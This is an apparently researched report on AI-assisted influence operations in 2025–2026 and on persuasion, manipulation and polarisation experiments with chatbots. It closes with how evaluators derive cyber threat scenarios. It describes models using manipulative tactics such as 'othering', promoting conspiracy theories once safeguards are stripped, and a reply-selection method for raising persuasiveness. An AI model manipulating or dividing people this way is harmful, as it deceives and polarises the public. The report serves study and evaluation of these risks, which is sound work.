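| 2 | It appears on several platforms without spreading to new communities, or spreads to new communities on only one platform |
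| 3 | Real communities pick it up on several platforms |
| 4 | It leaves social media, and mainstream news outlets repeat it |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a change in policy or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

In the coal-plant town, a false story that circulates only in one Facebook group belongs in Category 1. It moves to Category 2 if groups in the next town start sharing it, and to Category 3 if TikTok users also share it. It reaches Category 4 if the regional newspaper covers it, Category 5 if the governor reposts it, and Category 6 if the council holds a vote based on it. An operation can skip categories, because a governor may repost a story that hardly anyone else has seen.

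The scale measures who repeated a message and where, but not how many people believed it or whether they became more hostile to each other. Its advantage is that investigators can often apply it without surveys or a platform's private data.

OpenAI applied it to several operations that it exposed in 2025:

| Operation | Apparent origin | What investigators could see | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
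| Sneer Review | China | Two TikTok videos with 25,000 likes in total; about 10,000 views for a typical post by its main X account | Low end of 3, if the engagement was real |
| High Five | A marketing company in the Philippines | Thousands of comments; none of those found received ten or more replies, likes or shares | 2 |
| Stop News | Russia | 172 followers for its main X account; 63,300 views for its most popular TikTok video | 2, reduced from 3 |
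| Nine—emdash Line | China | Little or no engagement with most posts | 2 |

High Five shows that a campaign can produce many comments and still make up only a small share of a discussion. Its operators wanted to flood the comment sections of news stories with praise for Marcos and criticism of the vice-president, Sara Duterte. They generated several hundred comments for one Facebook post by a television network. That post received about 23,000 comments in total, so theirs would have been only one or two in every hundred.

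Investigators can easily overrate an operation, as OpenAI did with Stop News. In 2024 OpenAI put the operation in Category 3, largely because British websites appeared to have formed partnerships with it. The French government agency VIGINUM and other researchers later found that these partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add propaganda to the sites without the owners' knowledge, which was a minor computer intrusion.

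Like Anthropic's reports on intruders, these ratings cover only operators whom the company caught using its own models. OpenAI may also have stopped some campaigns before they found an audience; it thought Sneer Review was still at an early stage. OpenAI has an interest in showing that it catches abuse early, although it published the follower and view counts that let readers judge for themselves.

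### Russian operations in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a larger test. Several Russian operations tried to influence them, and researchers watched closely.

Researchers use the name Storm-1516 for an operation that films actors, often replaces their faces using AI, and passes the resulting false testimony to influencers. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) traces one attempt. On 20 October, an X account that was about a month old and had few followers posted two fraudulent videos about a Democratic Senate candidate. Fifteen accounts that Darren Linvill of Clemson University identified as bots immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and other accounts then shared those posts in replies to politicians and journalists. Alethea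 counted about 857,000 views for one of the videos within 24 hours. By late the following day, X had suspended the original account and one of the large accounts, and the other two large accounts had deleted their posts.

AI probably helped make the videos, but the order of events suggests that the large accounts brought most of the audience. At least one of these accounts had advertised for paid partnerships on X. If the video spread only on X, it would belong in Category 2 despite its 857,000 views, because Nimmo's scale is based on the number of platforms and communities reached.

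Other videos, probably from the same network, targeted Sherrod Brown in Ohio and James Talarico in Texas. *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (Swenson, 2026) reports that X removed the first posts but that copies remained, some with hundreds of shares. Hany Farid, who studies fake media at Dartmouth College, called the Brown video "fairly low-tech". It used the name and photograph of a former intern, who told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were invented. Such videos can harm the people in them even if they don't change any votes.

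Matryoshka, which imitates the videos and front pages of real news organisations, produced more material. Bloomberg examined 130 of its fakes from 10 September to 9 October and found that they concerned 29 of the 36 races for governor and 20 of the 35 for the Senate. Most of the fakes gained little real attention. The Greek news site Enikos, which summarises the investigation, reports that many posts gained tens or hundreds of thousands of views in their first hour and then almost none. Real interest usually fades gradually. The posts also had very few likes or shares for their view counts. One video about Talarico reached 35,000 views from an account that had 35 followers and had previously posted only in Japanese.

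Doppelgänger concentrated on replies. Alethea found more than 50 false personas that each posted once between 7 and 9 October. Over 1,000 other accounts then replied to popular posts by politicians, news outlets and sports accounts, quoting the personas' posts without adding any text. Keyword searches miss such replies. Each account posted only about once every 14 minutes, slowly enough to look unremarkable, but together they posted about 80 replies a minute. Alethea estimated that there were at least 150,000 replies, or roughly 3,000 for every original post, and found that individual posts drew little authentic engagement. Most of this required ordinary automation rather than advanced AI.

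The view counts in these cases are not directly comparable. The abrupt stop in Matryoshka's counts suggests that its operators bought or generated views, while accounts with established followings helped spread the Storm-1516 video. Without data from X, outsiders cannot determine how many of the 857,000 views came from humans, from different people or from American voters.

### One post in nine

Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, looked for fake accounts in the discussion of six midterm campaigns in Georgia, Kansas, Maine, Michigan and Ohio, rather than following known operations. It examined about 274,000 posts by 168,000 accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X between 31 August and 19 October. According to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*, which summarises a New York Times report, Cyabra classified about 19,300 accounts, or 11.5%, as fake or coordinated, and judged about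 one post in nine inauthentic. However, real users accounted for 99.8% of all views on X.

If both figures described the same posts, the contrast would be striking. One-ninth of the posts would have drawn 0.2% of the views, and an average real post would have had

(0.998 ÷ 0.889) ÷ (0.002 ÷ 0.111) ≈ 62

times as many views as an average inauthentic one. But the figures are not clearly comparable. The share of posts covers four platforms, while the share of views covers only X. UA.News also leaves it unclear whether "all views" means views of posts about these campaigns or of everything on the site. If it includes football and celebrity news, the 99.8% reveals almost nothing about the election discussion. Nobody should quote the factor of 62 as a finding.

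The calculation does show why the number of posts is not a measure of reach. A fake account can publish thousands of posts that the platform shows to almost nobody. Cyabra found one in Kansas that did not exist before April and has since published nearly 11,000 posts. Fake accounts also tend to post where each post gets little attention. Cyabra's *Inauthentic Activity in the Run-up to Election Day 2026* describes them as concentrated in the replies to candidates. In Georgia, as many as one in four replies on X came from such accounts during periods that included debate week, according to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026). Voters who read only the candidates' own posts that week would have seen none of these accounts.

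A share of views can also understate an operation's reach. If Storm-1516 pays an influencer to post a video, the influencer is a real user, so every view of the post may count as real. The 99.8% would then include the most effective covert distribution.

Cyabra's classifications also call for some caution. The company sells fake-account detection, and it relies on AI tools and hundreds of indicators, such as account age and repeated talking points, that outsiders cannot easily check. Enthusiastic real people can look like fake accounts. Cyabra did not establish who ran the networks, and it believes that some of the profiles are run by people posing as someone else rather than by software. The figure of one post in nine is therefore an estimate of inauthentic activity, and the amount of AI-generated or foreign propaganda may be quite different.

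### Findings since the vote

Accounts published after the election mostly describe foreign interference as limited. CNA, citing the New York Times and Politico, reports that the efforts by Russia, Iran and others appeared minimal overall and that the expected surge around election day did not happen. There was no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems or altered the count. Open Measures' *After the Vote*, published on 24 November by a company that monitors harmful online content, found that the election results heightened tensions within political communities but did not lead to disruptive activity.

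Before the vote, officials had sounded more worried. A classified American report described a large Russian campaign that used AI to produce material faster and reach more people, with the aim of creating chaos and distrust, according to UA.News' *U.S. intelligence has uncovered a covert Russian campaign*. Both accounts can be right, since a large campaign can have little effect. Platforms may also have limited the effect by removing accounts. X reported removing more than 13,000 accounts linked to Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns in October, though nobody can observe how many people those accounts would otherwise have reached.

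A full public assessment may take more than a year. The US government released its declassified report on foreign interference in the November 2022 midterms only in December 2023, according to CNN's *China, Russia, Iran and Cuba all tried to meddle* (2023). At the same pace, the equivalent for 2026 would appear around December 2027. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation has reason to emphasise Russian interference, but it declined to quantify the effect. Its acting head told Glavcom, in *Стало відомо, як Росія намагалася вплинути на проміжні вибори у США*, that an estimate would have to consider reach, engagement and possible changes in voting behaviour as well as the number of fakes.

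Election results are also a poor measure of division. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat was the slow erosion of trust in institutions. The existence of convincing fakes lets people dismiss genuine evidence as fabricated. Counts of votes, views or deleted accounts would not measure this distrust, and a campaign could add to it even if investigators exposed all its videos.

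### Is supply or distribution the limit?

Sceptics expected results like these. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) responded to fears that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personal. They argued that the internet already holds far more falsehoods than anyone reads. Only a minority of people consume many of them, and they seek them out, often because they distrust mainstream institutions or hold strong partisan views. A larger supply does not create more such people. They added that propagandists could already make convincing fakes with older tools. They also argued that personalised messages still have to reach the right person, and that tailoring adds less persuasive power than people tend to assume.

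Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested part of this argument in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem*. About half of the examples they examined, drawn from elections around the world, were not meant to deceive. For the rest, they judged that people could have made similarly misleading content cheaply without AI. They argue that the demand for misinformation deserves more attention than the technology used to produce it.

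A case from Israel's election in October 2026 fits their argument. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu shared a television channel's report of heavy turnout in Arab areas, with a picture of crowds that the Israeli organisation FakeReporter found to be AI-generated. The post had more than two million views, about two-thirds of all the views FakeReporter counted for misleading election-day posts, according to ynet's *תורים שלא היו, פתקים שלא הושחתו*. It reached that many people because Netanyahu shared it. In 2015 he had drawn wide attention with a filmed warning about Arab turnout that used no AI.

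Spending money openly on distribution doesn't guarantee an effect either. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified nearly 300 AI-generated advertisements in the American midterms, backed by over $187 million. Most came from Republican sponsors, but the Democrats won. Some of the most provocative advertisements attacked Abdul El-Sayed and Talarico, who both won their races. Both might have won by more without the advertisements, so this is weak evidence about persuasion, but it does show that reaching people and persuading them are separate obstacles.

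The sceptics' argument about demand is weaker against campaigns to deepen hostility than against campaigns to change opinions. A supporter of the coal plant does not want to hear arguments against it, but may enjoy reading posts that make them angrier at its opponents. The existing demand among committed partisans may therefore be enough for a campaign to deepen hostility. Linvill thinks that persuasion is extremely difficult but that an operation can reinforce existing beliefs. Lisa Kaplan, who founded Alethea, says that false posts in the last days of an election campaign are mainly meant to arouse anger or fear and so affect who votes.

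Distribution is not a fixed limit either, because operators can pay influencers, whose audiences already trust them. CNN found in 2024 that a registered Russian agent had paid an American influencer to post false videos about election fraud, according to NPR. AI can increase a campaign's reach just by making text cheaper to produce, because operators can spend the savings on influencers. For example, a hypothetical operation might spend $30,000 a month on writers and $70,000 on influencers. If AI cuts the cost of writing to $3,000, the operators can move the other $27,000 to influencers and buy 39% more distribution for the same total.

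AI might also be used to create influencers. The blog Media Confidential (2026), summarising the New York Times, describes at least 304 TikTok accounts in which attractive AI-generated people promoted President Trump's politics. Several accounts, on TikTok or other platforms, gained more than 35,000 followers, and some posts passed 500,000 views. None was labelled as AI-generated, and Trump reposted material from at least one. Many of the TikTok accounts soon vanished, and follower counts can be false. If the followers were real, though, the accounts built an audience from nothing, which the sceptics consider difficult.

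The reply to the sceptics rests on observed campaigns in the case of paid influencers, but it is still a forecast for swarms of agents. No published case shows agents making friends, gaining the trust of a real community and then turning its members against each other without a person directing the work. Language models can already hold a conversation well enough to attempt this. But an operator would also have to keep hundreds of accounts active for months on platforms that remove such accounts by the thousands, which costs more than writing their posts.

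## How persuasive is AI, and does persuasion measure the threat?

In experiments, AI chatbots now change people's political opinions more than expert human persuaders. But researchers pay the participants to hold these conversations, and most of the effect fades within months. Nearly all the experiments measure agreement with a policy or a factual claim, and few measure hostility between groups.

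### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can win support for closing a coal plant. They ask 1,000 residents to rate the statement "the plant should close" from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). They then randomly assign each resident to chat with an AI that either argues for closure (the treatment group) or discusses something unrelated, such as cooking (the control group). Afterward, everyone rates the statement again.

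If both groups start at an average of 50, and the treatment group ends at 58 and the control group at 51, the effect is 58 − 51 = 7 points. The control group is needed because ratings can change for other reasons, such as a news report that morning. Random assignment makes it likely that the groups are otherwise alike. Researchers may also ask the same people again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains.

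The 7-point effect here is an average, so it doesn't mean that 7% of residents changed sides. Every resident might have moved by 7 points, or 14 in every 100 might have moved by 50 points while the rest didn't move. A resident who goes from 20 to 27 still opposes closure. In studies that report the share of people who agree, a 7-point effect means that seven more people in every 100 agree. Researchers describe both results in "percentage points", so two similar figures may mean different things.

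### Propaganda from an early model

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) was an early study comparing real propaganda with articles written by GPT-3, a model long obsolete. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that probably served the Russian or Iranian state. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from each article, along with unrelated articles as examples of style, and had it write new articles on the same topics. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 Americans. Each person read articles on two of the topics and answered questions about the other four without reading anything on them.

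Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propagandists' main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the US–Mexico border. Agreement rose to 47.4% among readers of the original propaganda and 43.5% among readers of GPT-3's articles. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles failed to make the intended claim. Without them, the gap between GPT-3 and the human propagandists was no longer statistically significant.

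These effects are large, probably in part because few people had a firm opinion on such obscure claims. Respondents also answered right after reading, with no follow-up. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model could do the work of a propagandist's writers, but not that its influence would last. The later DCWeekly experiment in *Generative propaganda* had a similar result. It used only articles about the war in Ukraine so that the site's change of topics would not distort the comparison.

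### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested how much this matters in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

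The experiments also compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

- **More computing power.** Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
- **Further training by the developer.** Two versions of GPT-4o, probably of the same size, differed by 3.5 points.
- **Personal information.** Telling the model about the participant's views or background added less than half a point on average.
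- **Instructions.** A model told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could.

The small effect of personal information is evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by tailoring arguments to each of them. More worryingly, Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open-weight model generate several possible replies, and trained a second model to choose the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as the effect of one version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. An operator with modest resources could do the same without any developer's safeguards.

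Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a model with every advantage they tested would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. The false claims may appear because a model under pressure to produce many facts runs out of true ones. Even so, a propagandist whose central claim is false can use a model to defend it with many statements, some true and some not.

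### Debate champions and professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who had trained to persuade. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations, and nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Three of the experiments measured opinions on British policy issues:

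| Persuaders | Preparation and incentives | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | A £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice; prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice; £140 an hour; the same prizes | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | Choice of issues; about eight hours of paid research; the same prizes | 8.3 |
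| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About eight more hours studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

No individual human persuader did reliably better than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its average reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Because they made the conversation less enjoyable as well, the experiment does not prove that the number of claims was the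 whole cause. Conditions with more claims were, however, consistently more persuasive.

In an influence operation, a false persona that posts 290-word replies within a second would look suspicious. Personas that write short comments at a human pace would probably lose the AI's advantage over good debaters, but they could still argue about as well as good debaters do, and in thousands of conversations at once. Readers would also be poor at detecting falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied.

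The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The ratio of about three to one is imprecise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Canvassers also usually speak to people rather than type to them.

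When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. An operator could avoid much of this decay by waiting until the week before a vote, but one trying to change a society over years would have to keep talking to people.

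### Manipulation and its success

A persuasion score doesn't measure abuse, because honest arguments can also change minds. Google DeepMind researchers tried to separate manipulation from honest persuasion in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which counts influence as manipulation when it bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason.

The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. One group chatted with a model told to use manipulative tactics. Another chatted with a model given a hidden goal but told not to deceive. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

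In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for them and in 8.8% when they had not. Both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did and persuaded more people to sign a petition, but the more manipulative version was not significantly more successful. The effects were strongest in finance and weakest in health, and participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. A developer that tests only British or American users could therefore misjudge the effect elsewhere.

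One tactic on DeepMind's list, "othering and maligning", comes close to sowing division. It means presenting a group as alien or bad. Conversations with this tactic were more likely to change the participant's belief, while those with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to. These are only correlations, and the model may have chosen its tactics in response to how a participant was already reacting. DeepMind also measured only beliefs about the policy, not how participants felt about the group the model had maligned.

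### Paid participants and voters who scroll past

Participants in Hackenburg's 2026 experiments received about £12 an hour, and their political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A voter who comes across the same chatbot on a phone can ignore it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps: a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments ensure that participants receive the message and measure only whether they accept it.

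To see how many people would receive the message, Chen and colleagues bought an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. It reached 8,253 users, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If each of those 73 moved by 13 points, the average across everyone who saw the advertisement would be about 0.1 points.

Chen and colleagues' results on acceptance were also more modest. In two experiments with more than 10,000 Americans, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements or a video of a teacher. The models were older than those in the 2026 experiments, and they were told to listen, show compassion and build rapport. Hackenburg's 2025 experiments found that a similar approach was less effective than simply telling a model to be persuasive. Chen's chatbots also typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation,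 about as many as the later ones wrote in a single reply. A newer model with different instructions might well have been more persuasive than the advertisements.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues combined the two steps into a price:

cost per persuaded person = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who are persuaded.

In their first experiment, both the video and the chatbot raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained a month later, and the calculation uses that figure. They assumed that the chatbot would persuade 5% of people who held a conversation with it, and that the effect of advertisements would be only 1% as large outside an experiment, which gives 0.05%.

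| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed share persuaded | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| Chatbot, with users recruited by an ordinary Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, with users recruited by a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, with paid participants from the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |

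The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends on different assumptions about how well each method works outside an experiment. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect would survive. The 1% figure was the lowest answer, and the median was 14%. At the median, a YouTube advertisement would persuade 0.7% of viewers and cost about $7 per person persuaded ($0.05 ÷ 0.007), roughly a seventh to a tenth of the chatbot's cost. Chen and colleagues did not discount the chatbot's effect, although they noticed that people recruited on Meta engaged with it less than paid participants did. If the effect on those recruited by the ordinary Meta advertisement were half as large, the chatbot's cost would double to about $147 per person persuaded.

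Almost all the chatbot's cost comes from finding people to talk to it. Running the model cost about $0.05 per conversation. If people were already using the chatbot, and the same 5% were persuaded, the cost would be $0.05 ÷ 0.05, or $1 per person persuaded. A company that slanted its own popular chatbot could pay this little, and perhaps so could an operator who planted falsehoods in the chatbot's answers. An operator who has to buy attention would pay closer to the prices in the table.

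The cheapest method can also reach only a limited number of people. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, so an operator who reached all of them and persuaded 5% would gain 5,500 people and have no more users to recruit. Chen and colleagues estimated that reaching 130 million American adults with the Meta advertisement would persuade about 57,000. They thought this might be too high because people may respond more readily to a university's advertisement than to a campaign's.

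They measured support for a policy but describe these gains as votes, and a person can change their mind about college tuition without changing their vote. Their prices also leave out the cost of running the false personas that a covert operation needs.

### Opinion and hostility

Even a perfect estimate of persuasion would not measure division. Suppose supporters of closing the coal plant rate closure at 70 on average and opponents rate it at 30, a gap of 40 points. A chatbot that moves everyone 10 points towards closure leaves them at 80 and 40, with the same gap. If one chatbot instead moves supporters up 10 points and another moves opponents down 10, the groups end at 80 and 20, and the gap grows to 60. An experiment would record a 10-point effect for all three chatbots. Neither the effect nor the gap measures whether the residents have come to dislike each other more.

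Researchers usually measure that dislike with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a group from 0 to 100 degrees. They call hostility between political parties affective polarisation, to distinguish it from disagreement about policies. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used the thermometer in an experiment on X that *Science* published in 2025.

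The participants were 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who agreed to install a browser extension in the summer of 2024. A language model checked the political posts in their feeds for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It marked posts with at least four of the eight as hostile. Participants saw their normal feeds for three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and added them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

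Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues note that American attitudes had taken about three years to change that much. The true effects could be much smaller, because the margins of error extend almost to zero. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether the effects lasted longer. Still, participants were using their own feeds during a real election campaign, which makes this better evidence about division than a larger effect from a paid conversation about policy.

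The extension added an average of about 11 hostile posts per person per day, taken from other participants' feeds and matched to each reader's political side. AI did not have to write any of them, because X already had enough hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues could put these posts in front of every participant, which an outside operator cannot do. This suggests that whoever controls the ranking of posts has more power to divide people than someone who can only produce more of them.

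### Chatbots that reconcile

Chatbots can also reduce hostility. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Americans' warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 points after a conversation with a chatbot. The gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell from 53.4 to 47.2 among Democrats and from 45.1 to 39.9 among Republicans. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested chatbots that took an unexpected position, either as a member of the participant's own party who disagreed with them or as a member of the other party who agreed. Unlike most persuasion studies, it separately measured dislike of the other party, perceived disagreement between the parties and the participants' own positions.

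Both experiments were designed to bring people together. A chatbot that played an insulting member of the other party might divide them, but the results cannot show how well that would work.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans on whether AI can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. In the first, participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size was not statistically significant, so debunking had no clear advantage over promoting on average.

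The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and raised belief in them by 11.9 points. Instructing it to use only accurate arguments cut this effect to 4.6 points, but it could still reduce belief about as well as before. The newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. Neither the accuracy instruction nor the refusals would stop an operator with an open-weight model.

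Two other results are more encouraging. After the first experiment, a corrective conversation reduced belief in the promoted theories to 5.8 points below its starting level. Arguments against a theory also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguments for it had little effect. But the researchers could correct everyone they had misled, while the victims of a covert campaign may never see a correction.

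Corrections may also work while events are still developing. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation, which resembles the hours after a power cut. But to correct false claims about a power cut, a chatbot would need reliable information about the cause, which officials may not have yet.

A chatbot does not seem to need to pass as human to persuade people. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between a chatbot that claimed to be human and one that said it was an AI. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations reduced these beliefs even when participants perceived the AI as human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded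 that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI, which suggests that some users do view them less favorably for being AI.

Reconciling people may still be harder than dividing them, because committed partisans may not want to hear from the other side.

### What nobody has tested

Almost all these experiments exposed one person to one AI for a few minutes, or changed one person's feed for a week. No published experiment has tested what a swarm of AI agents could do to a community over months. Repeated contact might add to the effect, or people might tire of the agents and leave. Hackenburg's 2026 study lists the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future work.

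Such an experiment would be difficult to run. Residents talk to each other, so researchers could not expose half of a town to the agents and use the other half as a control group. They would have to assign whole towns at random, and 40 towns with 10,000 residents each would give them only 40 independent observations. They would also have to increase hostility among people who had not agreed to take part, which an ethics board should refuse. Simulations and studies of real campaigns avoid this problem but are less reliable evidence of cause and effect.

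These results also don't measure a general loss of trust. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that trust in AI rose more among people the chatbot had argued into a conspiracy theory than among those it had argued out of one, but they did not test whether participants became less willing to believe accurate news.

An ordinary persuasion test could miss a successful campaign to undermine trust. If an operator floods a town with five incompatible false explanations for a blackout, average belief in each may hardly change, so the test would show almost no persuasion. To detect the damage, researchers would have to give residents an accurate report afterwards and measure whether residents believed it less than people who had never seen the false explanations.

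## How do evaluators decide which capabilities enable these attacks?

Before they test a model, evaluators at companies, government institutes and universities have to decide which of its abilities matter. They look for enabling capabilities, meaning abilities without which a threat scenario would be impossible, or much harder or more expensive. A test can help them anticipate an attack only if it measures something the attack depends on. A model's score in a persuasion experiment, for example, may reveal little about a campaign meant to make neighbours hate each other rather than agree on anything.

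### Working back from the harm

Evaluators usually name an outcome to prevent, write a threat scenario that leads to it, find the step that stops most attackers today, and ask which model capability would remove that obstacle. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says this work typically begins with the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. It also advises evaluators to write down their assumptions about who would carry out an attack and what skills, tools and resources it requires.

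Suppose the outcome is a long blackout in one city, and the attackers are ten experienced criminal hackers, none of whom has ever worked in a power station. They have to enter the power company's office network, reach its control systems, work out which commands would cut the power, and send them before anyone intervenes. If their chances of completing these steps are 80%, 50%, 5% and 50% (invented figures), the whole attack succeeds with a probability of

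0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%.

If attackers have a 1% chance of disrupting a plant, a model that raised their chance of getting into the office network from 80% to 100% would raise their overall chance of success to only 1.25%. A model that raised their chance of understanding the plant from 5% to 50% would raise it to 10%. The evaluator should therefore care less about how well the model writes deceptive emails than about whether it can interpret a plant's drawings and predict what a command would do.

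By contrast, a state team that employs its own power engineers already understands the plant. Its main obstacle might be staying hidden for months, so an evaluator would test whether a model helps intruders avoid detection. Because the main obstacle depends on the attacker, the Frontier Model Forum wants the assumptions about attackers in writing. The obstacle can also change as models improve, since hackers who can learn about power stations from a model will then be limited by something else.

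### Meta's outcomes, scenarios and capabilities

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's policy for its most capable models, follows this method openly. The second version, from April 2026, sets out three cyber outcomes, each with a threat scenario and examples of enabling capabilities:

| Outcome to prevent | Threat scenario | Examples of enabling capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper or easier cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | AI contributes substantially to a break-in at an organisation with typical security for its kind, at far lower cost or in far less time than without frontier AI | Running a whole intrusion without setting off alarms; personalised phishing on a massive scale; malware that evades common defences; mapping complex networks much faster than a professional |
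| Automated discovery and use of critical unknown flaws in popular software, with the same scale of harm | AI finds and exploits flaws that expert teams would need a month or more, on average, to find | Reliably finding and exploiting flaws in large, real programs |
| The same scale of harm through fraud, extortion and scams | AI automates steps such as choosing victims, talking to them and moving the money | Moving funds through chains of accounts despite checks for money laundering; running tens of thousands of realistic accounts across platforms |

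Meta developed these scenarios through workshops and other exercises with its staff and, where appropriate, outside experts. It included an outcome only if it met four conditions. The harm must have a traceable path that testers can simulate. It must be large, devastating and potentially irreversible. It must be "net new", meaning that it could not be caused on that scale, by those attackers or at that cost using existing tools without general-purpose AI. Finally, its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

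None of the capabilities on the list concerns operational technology, although that is where the criminals in the blackout example would most need help. Meta says that it leaves out some steps and capabilities for security reasons, so its internal list may cover operational technology. Meta also mentions attacks on power grids and water treatment under "physical autonomy", a category it considers too immature for firm tests.

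The ability to run tens of thousands of believable accounts is also what an influence operation most needs, because maintaining false personas takes more resources than writing their posts. Meta's framework lists this ability only as a tool for fraud. It has no outcome for influence operations and leaves harms that unfold gradually to Meta's other safety processes. Testing this ability for fraud could still help evaluators assess covert campaigns.

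Meta then turns the capabilities into tests with cut-offs. For break-ins and software flaws, it starts with simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player proves a successful hack by retrieving a hidden piece of text. It uses a measure called pass@10, the chance that a model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. A model that solves a challenge in only 13% of single attempts reaches

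1 − 0.87<sup>10</sup> ≈ 75%,

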